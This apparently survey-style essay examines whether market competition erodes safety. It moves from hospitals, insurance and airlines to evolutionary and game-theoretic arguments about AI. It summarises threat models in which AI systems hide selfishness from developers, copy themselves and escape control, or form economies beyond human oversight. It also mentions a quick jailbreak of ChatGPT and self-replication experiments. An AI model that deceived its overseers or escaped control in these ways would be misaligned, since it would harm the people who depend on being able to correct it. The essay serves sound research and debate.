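Reputation therefore works only if a firm has profit to lose, and competition can erode that profit. Klein and Leffler still expected prices to stay above cost, because buyers distrust a seller with nothing to lose. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews theoretical work which finds that reputation often makes up for missing information about safety, but less effectively as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike.

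The more serious problem with rare harms is that people discover them slowly. If a missing safeguard causes 1 extra crash per 100,000 trips, someone who makes 200 trips a year would wait 500 years on average to experience one. Crash records from a whole fleet would reveal the problem much sooner, so it matters whether anyone collects and publishes them. Car insurers have jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, which lets buyers compare a quality they could not otherwise see.

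Customers who can see a difference in safety may pay for it. Competition for these customers can even push spending on safety above the efficient level, much as in Tsoy's model. Similarly, a bank can charge for a telephone line with human staff if customers consider phone service when they choose a bank. Customers who can't afford the charge have to use the automated line. Buyers also pay only for what they care about. Shleifer doubts that their willingness to pay protects child workers, because in the short run people want cheaper shoes and most don't care who makes them.

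Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) contains the best-known argument that competition promotes fairness. Suppose two groups of workers are equally productive, but prejudice elsewhere has pushed one group's hourly wage down to 18 dollars while the other earns 20. An employer who refuses to hire the cheaper group pays 2 dollars more for each hour of work, so an unprejudiced rival with lower costs can take the business. Shleifer describes his own analysis as closely related to Becker's. The similarity is a reason to doubt that competition improves or corrupts morals in general, since it makes both decency and bigotry harder for owners to afford when they cost money.

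Becker's argument doesn't apply where discrimination is profitable. If customers are prejudiced, an employer who gives in to them may earn more. Discrimination can also be profitable where nobody is prejudiced. Suppose a lender expects to lose $40 per loan to one group of borrowers and $60 per loan to another group of the same size, and charges everyone $50 to cover the losses. If a rival charges the safer group $45, that group leaves, and the first lender collects $50 from borrowers who cost it $60. It must then charge the riskier group more or close. If it charges more, reliable borrowers in that group pay extra because of other people's defaults. Software can make this easier by finding stand-ins for group membership, such as a postcode, even where the law forbids lenders to use membership itself. Researchers have since tested Becker's prediction on automated lenders.

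Shleifer bases his optimism on economic growth. He rejects the view that customers and investors will eventually correct bad conduct, because decent firms may close before that happens. But competition also drives innovation and makes societies richer. Richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as buyers and through governments that enforce rules, and he adds that growth tends to make moral views more inclusive. This argument concerns whole societies over decades. At 2% annual growth, incomes rise by only about a tenth in five years, and a software practice may spread through an industry in that time.

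### English hospitals under two sets of rules

English hospitals provide a test of these ideas in a setting without automation. The National Health Service (NHS) pays for treatment from taxes, and patients pay nothing. From 1991, local health authorities bought care from hospitals that competed for their contracts. The authorities could negotiate both price and quality but had very little information about quality. The government promoted this competition until 1995, played it down from 1996 and actively discouraged it after 1997.

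Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes over time and differences between areas to estimate the effect of competition. They measured quality by the death rate among heart-attack patients. Where hospitals faced more competition, death rates were higher but waiting times were shorter. This suggests that hospitals reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, and cut back on aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

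In the working paper behind that article, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled the benefit of better medical technology. Propper and colleagues acknowledged that hospitals might have shifted effort from emergency care to services that buyers could more easily get elsewhere, and that overall quality could even have risen as a result. The employee in Holmström and Milgrom's model shifts effort in much the same way.

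In 2006 the government required family doctors to offer patients a choice of hospitals. It also extended fixed prices to almost all hospital treatment, so hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. If the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient, a hospital gains by attracting more patients, and it has to attract them through quality. A new booking system displayed waiting times, and from 2007 a public website gave information on quality, including death rates.

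*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the reform. It measured concentration by the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal hospitals. To keep a hospital's quality from influencing this measure, it used factors such as distance to predict where patients would go. A 10% fall in concentration went with a 2.46% fall in the heart-attack death rate, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2%. Patients also went home sooner, and hospitals spent no more. The same method showed no effect between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, which is evidence that death rates were not already diverging between areas.

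The immediate benefit was small because average market concentration fell by less than 3%. Gaynor and colleagues used the effect on deaths from all causes to estimate a gain of 3,354 years of life, worth about £227 million, at a time when the NHS cost about £100 billion a year.

Later research casts doubt on even this gain. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, analysed individual records from 2002 to 2010, including those of 288,279 heart-attack patients. Unlike earlier researchers, they allowed for different types of heart attack and for changes over time in how a patient's characteristics affect the risk of death. They found no statistically significant effect of the reform on deaths from heart attack or stroke. Deaths after hip fracture fell by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 3.5%, but the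 confidence interval almost included zero. They also cite Skellern (2017), who found that competition reduced the improvement patients reported after planned hip and knee replacements. This is awkward for supporters of the reform, since patients can choose their hospital for a planned operation. A critic writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, argued that the favourable studies rested on dubious assumptions about hospital records and that competition had a marginal benefit at best.

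Another weakness of the studies of deaths is that heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital, so competition can affect their death rate only by changing the hospital's general management or the effort left over for emergencies. Because the 2006 reform changed prices, choice and information together, these results also can't show how much the better information contributed. The hospital studies are fairly good evidence that price competition can damage a quality that buyers can't see. They are weaker evidence that competition at fixed prices saves lives, though neither Gaynor and colleagues nor Moscelli and colleagues found that it increased emergency deaths.

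### Making the firm pay

Courts can raise $s$ directly. If they made the carrier pay for the full harm of every crash, its 2-dollar saving would cost it 10 dollars in expected damages. But some victims settle for less, and others don't know who caused their injury or can't prove it.

A safety standard can work before anyone gets hurt. Suppose $s$ is 0.1, so that the carrier still gains 1 dollar a trip by dropping the safeguard. If inspectors check one trip in 1,000, a fine of more than 1,000 dollars lifts $s$ above 0.2 and removes the gain. If they check one in 100,000, the fine must exceed 100,000 dollars, which a small carrier may be unable to pay. Shleifer expects governments with weak enforcement to lose most contests with cost-cutting firms. Inspectors can also enforce only what they can measure, so firms may keep the required rest records without making sure their drivers are rested.

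Liability is also limited when the harm is very large, because no court can collect more than the firm owns. A firm with assets $A$ that causes a greater harm $H$ has a liability share of at most $A/H$, even if every victim sues and wins. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms in this position take less care. In theory, a firm near bankruptcy may partly offset this by spending freely on precautions, because the money would otherwise go to its victims, but this effect is weak when the accident is very unlikely.

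For example, a firm might have 50 million dollars in assets and a safeguard that costs 60,000 dollars a year. Removing the safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a 1-billion-dollar disaster. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, but the firm's own expected loss is at most 50,000 dollars, so it removes the safeguard. It also has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay, which is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

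Now suppose the state requires the firm to insure against the full billion-dollar loss. An insurer that can check the safeguard will charge about 1 million dollars a year more if it is missing, so removing it is no longer profitable. An insurer that can't check must charge the same premium either way. The firm then has even less reason to keep the safeguard, because the insurer would also cover the 50 million that the firm used to have at risk. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the firm, by inspecting, and by refusing to pay when a firm has broken its policy's terms. The state could instead require firms to hold more assets. Theorists tend to favour asset requirements where a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the accident's size.

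Insurers also compete, and some have underpriced risks to gain market share. Others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers that would cover only catastrophes and come from a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. That insurer would have no rival to undercut its prices. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government action. He works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most measures to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. A voluntary measure doesn't raise $s$ unless customers, courts or insurers penalise firms that abandon it.

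Insurers also have limited assets. If a disaster would cost more than the insurer holds, $s$ is capped again, now by the combined assets of the firm and the insurer. And if everyone expects the government to pay the remainder, the premium will again be lower than the expected harm. For harms of that size, payment after the event can't provide the full incentive, and the state has to rely on rules it can enforce beforehand, such as licences and inspections.

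## Evolutionary arguments about AI systems and the replies

In the economic models, firms compete and software is one of their tools. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, treats AI systems themselves as the competing population. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicts that the systems that spread furthest will tend to act against human interests, even if many developers try to prevent it.

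Earlier writers on AI risk mostly worried about a single powerful system with a badly chosen goal. Hendrycks expects many companies to make many systems, and humans to gradually lose control as they compete. He thinks making every system obey its owner wouldn't solve this, because some owners will be malicious and competition can produce results that no owner wanted.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's first premise is that AI systems meet the *Lewontin conditions*, named after the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Together these suffice for natural selection. AI systems vary because companies build them for different purposes. They inherit traits because developers reuse the designs, data and code of earlier systems, or imitate a rival's. They differ in reproductive success because customers adopt some and abandon others. He gives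 web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome attracted users with new features while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Few critics dispute that AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and sell at different rates. But the same is true of breakfast cereals, so these traits alone give little reason to expect AI systems to seize power.

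The next premise is that competition will make selection shape AI systems more than their designers' intentions do. Hendrycks imagines a company that checks its AI's work carefully at first. After months without having to correct anything, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with vague ones, such as "find new ways to make money", and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business. If AI systems also come to design their successors, a generation could last minutes instead of years, and people would have little control over what the next one is like.

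This premise compares the strength of two forces, but Hendrycks measures neither and gives reasons only for the direction of one. A practice can have an advantage and still spread too slowly to matter, as with the careless firms that needed 114 periods to reach half of their market.

Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour *selfish* behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense. Animals help each other mainly when they are related, when they can expect help in return, or when cooperative groups outcompete other groups. Hendrycks doubts that any of these conditions would protect people, because humans and AI systems aren't related, humans will have little to offer in return once machines do everything better, and a group of AI systems that includes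 humans will probably lose to a group that doesn't.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He writes that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, washing machines were selfish, since they spread at the expense of people who washed clothes for a living. Examples that fit only this broad definition don't support his more alarming predictions about systems that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off.

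His last step explains why selfish systems would win. An agent whose instructions are "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can do, and a few more things besides. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the law-abiding agent, $B$ is the larger set and $\pi$ is the profit from an action, then

$$\max_{B}\pi\ \ge\ \max_{A}\pi .$$

The inequality is true if each action earns the same profit for both agents, but clients may treat the agents differently. Suppose an agent handles 100 contracts at $1,000 each and could gain an extra $5,000 by taking an illegal shortcut on one of them. If clients can recognise an agent that might cheat and pay it 6% less, it gains $5,000 from the shortcut but loses $6,000 in fees. If clients can't tell the agents apart, it keeps the whole $5,000 unless someone catches it. The argument from extra options is therefore strongest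 where buyers can't observe whether an agent behaves well, and much weaker where they can check.

### Has competition already made AI less safe?

Hendrycks offers the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety, since at each stage the systems could do more and people understood less about how they worked. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second under rules its programmers had written and could inspect. The later program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, and their developers discover some of their abilities only after release. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developer had tried to prevent this.

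The loss of transparency is real, but it is weak evidence about the effects of competition. A monopolist would also have wanted programs that could recognise faces and translate documents, tasks that hand-written rules did badly. University researchers with nothing to sell did much of the early work on deep learning. It is also hard to say that safety fell, because the systems' abilities changed so much. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess. A better test would compare systems built with the same technique by developers facing different levels of competition.

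### Selection and correction

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that people who predicted catastrophe from AI, unlike climate scientists, had not produced peer-reviewed formal models of how it would happen. He was writing about AI risk in general, but the complaint applies to Hendrycks, who cites the Price equation to justify the Lewontin conditions, not to forecast how fast any trait will spread.

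The equation can at least show what a forecast would need. Give each AI system a number $z$, which is 1 if the system is careless and 0 if it is careful, so that the average $\bar z$ is the careless share. Let $w$ be the number of copies that a system leaves in the next period, $\bar w$ the average of $w$, and $\Delta z$ the average difference between a system's copies and the system itself. Then

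$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when careless systems leave more copies than careful ones. The expectation term measures how copies differ from the original system, for example when a developer repairs a careless system before reusing it.

As an invented example of how the terms interact, suppose 10% of systems are careless and multiply by 1.05 each period, while the rest multiply by 1.03. The average growth factor is 1.032, and the covariance is $0.1\times0.9\times0.02=0.0018$. If every copy is exact, the careless share rises by $0.0018/1.032$, or about 0.17 percentage points, to 10.17%. If developers instead correct a fraction $c$ of the careless copies, the expectation term becomes $-0.105c/1.032$. Correcting about 1.7% of the careless copies is therefore enough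 to cancel the effect of selection.

More generally, if the careless share is $p$ and the growth factors are $w_1$ for careless systems and $w_0$ for careful ones, selection and correction balance when

$$c=\frac{(1-p)(w_1-w_0)}{w_1}.$$

With the same growth factors, developers who corrected 2% of careless copies each period would eventually eliminate carelessness, whatever its starting share. If they corrected only 1%, the careless share would rise to about 47.5% and stay there. If careless systems multiplied by 1.20 instead of 1.05, developers would have to correct almost 13% of the careless copies to hold their share at 10%.

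Careful systems can also become careless because a manager imitates a rival or a tuning program finds a loophole. If 1% of them do so each period, this adds about five times as much to the careless share as selection does.

The Price equation is an identity that holds whatever happens, so it can't by itself confirm Hendrycks's prediction. To meet Cowen's demand, someone would have to estimate how much faster careless systems spread and how often people correct them, and explain what determines both.

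### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions but deny that this is a reason to expect the systems to be selfish. They draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, family lines stay separate and change comes in small steps. AI companies, by contrast, constantly borrow ideas from each other, and their engineers make large, planned changes.

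Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting. They call a population domesticated if people control which members reproduce. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds became gentle and obedient. This process meets all the Lewontin conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. Similarly, people decided which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other language models.

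Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. His conditions for natural selection cover breeding as well as blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners, but his reasons for expecting selfishness come from blind selection. Hendrycks mentions the distinction in an appendix but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology.

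One objection is that a capable AI system could work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the objection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last, and developers who failed to respond. Boudry and Friederich don't claim to rule out dangerous deception that arises in other ways, such as through training.

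Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call "going feral". If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could take over, and the results could gravely endanger human societies.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety even without this danger. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army may want lethal AI. Whether selection favors efficiency over other values depends more on what the breeder wants than on whether selection is blind. Ash's monthly tests select routing software for low cost, and nothing in the process protects the drivers' rest.

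### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that dangerous technologies can become safer in a competitive market. Airlines compete partly on their reputation for safety, and a disaster can ruin an airline. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which destroyed one of its airliners, led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and national and international regulation, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from competition rather than regulation.

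The United States provides a partial test because it deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety regulator. With safety rules still in force, accident rates continued to fall, though they might have fallen faster without price competition. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. This fits the idea that competition affects safety mainly by leaving some firms with no money to spare.

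The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can do damage when regulators don't look closely. Boeing updated its old 737 design to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted to tell airlines that their 737 pilots could fly the new aircraft without simulator training. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing left a new piece of flight-control software out of the pilots' manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing lost enormous sums as a result, but too late to change its decision.

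Nuclear power, the other comparison in *The Selfish Machine?*, has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy, even counting accidents. However, for decades most reactors belonged to state companies or to regulated monopolies with guaranteed customers, so their record is weak evidence about the effects of competition. Catherine Hausman (2014) found a better test in the American electricity reforms of the late 1990s and early 2000s, after which nearly half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Federal safety rules stayed the same. She found no evidence that safety got worse, and some measures improved. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a strong incentive to avoid incidents that would close it.

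These cases support Boudry and Friederich's conclusion that competition need not erode safety, provided that consumer preferences, regulation and liability reward safe designs. Aviation and nuclear power had unusually favourable conditions. Airline passengers, for example, bear the risk of a crash themselves, investigators can usually find the cause, and crashes are widely reported.

Boudry and Friederich identify two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few known ways for a reactor to fail, while general-purpose AI can fail or be misused in countless ways. Engineers also understand how a reactor works much better than how a large neural network does. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, though they admit there were mishaps, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous.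 They think neither difference is a reason to expect AI to be selfish, but a system can be dangerous without being selfish, as the poisonous potatoes were.

### The dispute over "evolvable AI"

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They gave Tierra as an example of an ecosystem scenario. In this simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and some evolve into parasites. They warned that AI development was moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

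Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this movement is less clear than it looks. One of the paper's main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its descendants. Boudry counts this as breeding because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which descendants reproduce.

Müller and his co-authors had also argued that domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an AI model once its developer has published it. Boudry replies that crops and dogs had thousands of independent breeders too. He thinks breeders who want different things are less likely to produce a single selfish type. This is a good reply if their wishes differ, but if most of them want lower costs, having many breeders doesn't protect the values that cost money.

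Another objection was that firms may select AI systems for docility, but online platforms may later select them for engagement, or criminals for the ability to attack computers. Boudry accepts that this can cause harm but attributes the harm to human intentions, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. For the question of markets, this concession matters more than the point about blame, because a company that makes its product addictive for profit has put efficiency ahead of its customers' wellbeing, whether or not the process is blind in the biological sense.

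Boudry cites one piece of evidence that competition can also improve alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. The policy analyst Will Rinehart reports that successive models have scored better on alignment tests, and that the pressure to release new models has pushed companies to develop better alignment tools. The scores support Boudry only as far as the tests measure alignment accurately.

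Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, focus on this weakness. Breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Müller and colleagues add that making a system more useful can make it harder to control. Boudry doubts that intelligence brings a desire to escape control, and notes that chess computers became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming unruly. But a chess computer can act only on the board, so it is a poor guide to systems that can use bank accounts and write software.

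The two sides also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say that it makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. Such an ecosystem would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive attempts to delete them. Boudry expects that self-copying systems will escape at some point, and that attempts to remove them will favour those that are hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of humanity. Müller and colleagues reply that when experts disagree about a possible collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome in the experts'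 range.

Other researchers want measurements that would show when AI evolution is moving away from human-directed breeding. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess how far a deployed system can evolve, along with its abilities and biases. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends testing self-improving AI systems after each accepted update and across whole lines of descent, since small losses of safety can accumulate even if each version looks acceptable.

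### Twenty agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the disputed process. The researchers gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. The model wrote the new agent's instructions by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

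In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they produced. In a neutral version, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and copied the survivors at random. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
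|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens because the agents that worked through the problem, which were right more often, also used more tokens. The market never rewarded wrong answers as such. At first, the average agent in this market lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. Agents instructed to skip the working lasted longer and left more descendants. One set of evolved instructions began, "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

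None of the agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so they couldn't have been scheming. The neutral version roughly measures the expectation term in the Price equation, which here is the effect of repeated rewriting without selection. Accuracy tended to rise in that version, though the change was not statistically significant, so selection for low cost probably overcame an opposing effect from rewriting.

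The result supports part of each side's case. As Hendrycks would predict, a market produced behaviour that no designer had asked for. But the agents were fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, since people set the payment rule and controlled reproduction. When the rule rewarded accuracy, the same process made the agents much better at their job. In each case selection favoured the behaviour that the rule rewarded, and the token market's rule left out most of what a real customer would care about.

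Real customers who checked the sums would have stopped paying, and Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work. In some fields, they note, nobody can verify it or nobody does. They tested one model on one kind of task, had adjusted some settings in a pilot, and did not try a market that priced both accuracy and tokens. The experiment shows that selection on cost can destroy a quality the market does not price within 25 rounds, but not how often that happens in real markets.

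They also describe an earlier experiment that bears more directly on selfishness. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a game in which each could give resources to others, and kept the more successful half in each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. Selection did not favour selfishness in every population, although Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the differences came from changes in how strategies were copied rather than from selection.

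### Arguments that don't need selfish AI

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how competition can destroy something that every competitor values. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700. But an owner who then removes the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. That owner earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all remove their filters, they are back to earning nothing.

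Alexander lists four restraints that keep the world from being worse than it is. People may have *excess resources*, which let them give up an advantage. *Physical limitations* protect some values, since even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Competition may require *utility maximization*, as when companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. *Coordination* through laws, agreements or customs can stop everyone from making the harmful choice at once.

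Alexander fears that technology will weaken the first three. Machines don't need sleep, and if they do the work and much of the buying, businesses may have little reason to please people. But removing a physical limit can also remove the problem. A self-driving van, for example, needs no rest breaks because it has no driver to get tired. Alexander is less sure whether technology will help or hinder coordination. He ends by hoping for a superintelligent AI with human values that could overrule competition, which assumes that its builders would not be caught in a race themselves.

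The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that Alexander's reasoning applies to extreme competition, which is rare. Most people and firms have some slack, and they use it for things they value. The economist Elinor Ostrom had earlier documented communities that solved problems like the fish farmers' without a central government. In Alanya, Turkey, for example, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and moved along the coast each day so everyone had a turn at the best places. They could easily see who was in the wrong spot. Companies that run software on private servers would find it much harder to watch each other.

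Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then use it to replace most managers. Automated companies make deals faster, so they prefer to trade with each other. They gradually form a "production web" that mines, manufactures and ships with little human involvement. Boards and regulators can no longer follow what it does, and it eventually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. No system in the story hates people or plans to take over. If one company slows down, others take its place, so replacing any single decision-maker with a more careful one does not change the outcome.

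Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, replied in the discussion below Critch's essay that the systems in the story are misaligned. The companies' owners want to stay alive, so managers that served them would warn them and look for a way to avoid the danger. Christiano sees the main problem as building AI that does what its owner wants, while Critch thinks the relations between systems need separate work. The fish farm example gives Critch's view some support. A perfectly loyal adviser would correctly tell each owner that the lake was dying and that removing the filter would save that owner $299. The adviser could save the lake only by helping the owners reach an agreement they could enforce.

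*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, suggests more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. People can therefore withhold what an institution needs when it treats them badly. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose that power, even if each replacement is cheap, legal and popular.

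The changes can also reinforce each other. A company that earns more from automation can spend more on lobbying against limits on it, and a government that depends on that company for revenue has a reason to listen. This argument is especially important for the claim that nothing outside the market corrects the conflict between profit and other values. In aviation, courts, regulators and voters provide most of the correction, and Kulveit and his co-authors give a reason why all three might become less willing to provide it.

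The usual reply is that people would still own property and vote. *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers whether people with well-aligned AI could keep their share of wealth and influence by copying their rivals' successful strategies. Christiano thought this a reasonable starting point but listed ways it could fail, such as manipulation. Ownership also protects only people who own something. Pensioners are a more encouraging precedent, since they do little paid work and democracies still spend a great deal on them. However, workers expect to retire one day, so they have their own reason to support pensions.

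Oil states offer a test of part of the argument, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that increases in their reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. But Norway's government still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors are concerned with a government that could replace citizens in all these roles at once.

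## Game-theory models of competition between AI developers

Hendrycks and Critch both describe companies that would rather slow down but don't because a rival won't. Game theorists have built models to find out when that happens. They write down what each developer earns from every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

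### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete to build an AI system that is worth 100 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each can be careful or fast. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner's system is safe, while a fast winner's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs each firm a further $L$.

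If both are careful, each expects 50. If both are fast, each has half the chance of a prize that survives with probability 0.8, and both face a 0.2 chance of losing $L$, so each expects $40-0.2L$. If only one is fast, it wins safely with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.16. The table gives the payoffs of the firm whose choice is in the left-hand column:

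| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $50$ | $20-0.16L$ |
| Fast | $64-0.16L$ | $40-0.2L$ |

Against a careful rival, going fast pays if $64-0.16L>50$, which means $L$ below 87.5. Against a fast rival, it pays if $40-0.2L>20-0.16L$, which means $L$ below 500. When $L$ is below 87.5, going fast is therefore *dominant*, or better whatever the rival does, although both firms would earn more if both were careful. Above 500, being careful is dominant. Between the two, each firm wants to do what it expects the other to do, so both careful and both fast are equilibria. (A 2026 experiment has put people into a race to see what they choose.)

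When $L$ is between 200 and 500, firms may race even though each expects to lose by it. At $L=300$, for example, two fast firms each expect to lose 20, but a firm that slowed down alone would expect to lose 28, because it would give up most of its chance of winning and still suffer if its rival caused a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar range in a model of investment under uncertainty and calls it the "suicide region".

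A monopolist in this game would be careful, since it would earn 100 by being careful and at most 80 by hurrying. Competition therefore causes the danger here, partly because speed is useful only for beating a rival. A monopolist that was impatient for its profits would also have a reason to hurry.

$L$ includes only the firm's own losses. A developer that could never lose more than 80 would therefore go fast no matter how many other people a catastrophe harmed, which is the judgment-proof problem again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a more optimistic view of liability, arguing that the same fault in an AI system could cause either a survivable accident or an existential one, and that a developer can't tell beforehand which. Fear of having to pay for a survivable accident can then deter a release that also risks an existential one.

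### More competitors

The race is harder to stop when there are more firms. As in the two-firm game, the total prize is 100 and a fast firm is four times as likely to win as each careful one. With $L$ at 100, two firms can both be careful in equilibrium. With five firms, if only one goes fast, it wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 30, compared with 20 if it stays careful. Going fast is the dominant strategy for all five, but when they all do it, each has an expected loss of 4. With four firms all going fast, each has an expected payoff of zero.

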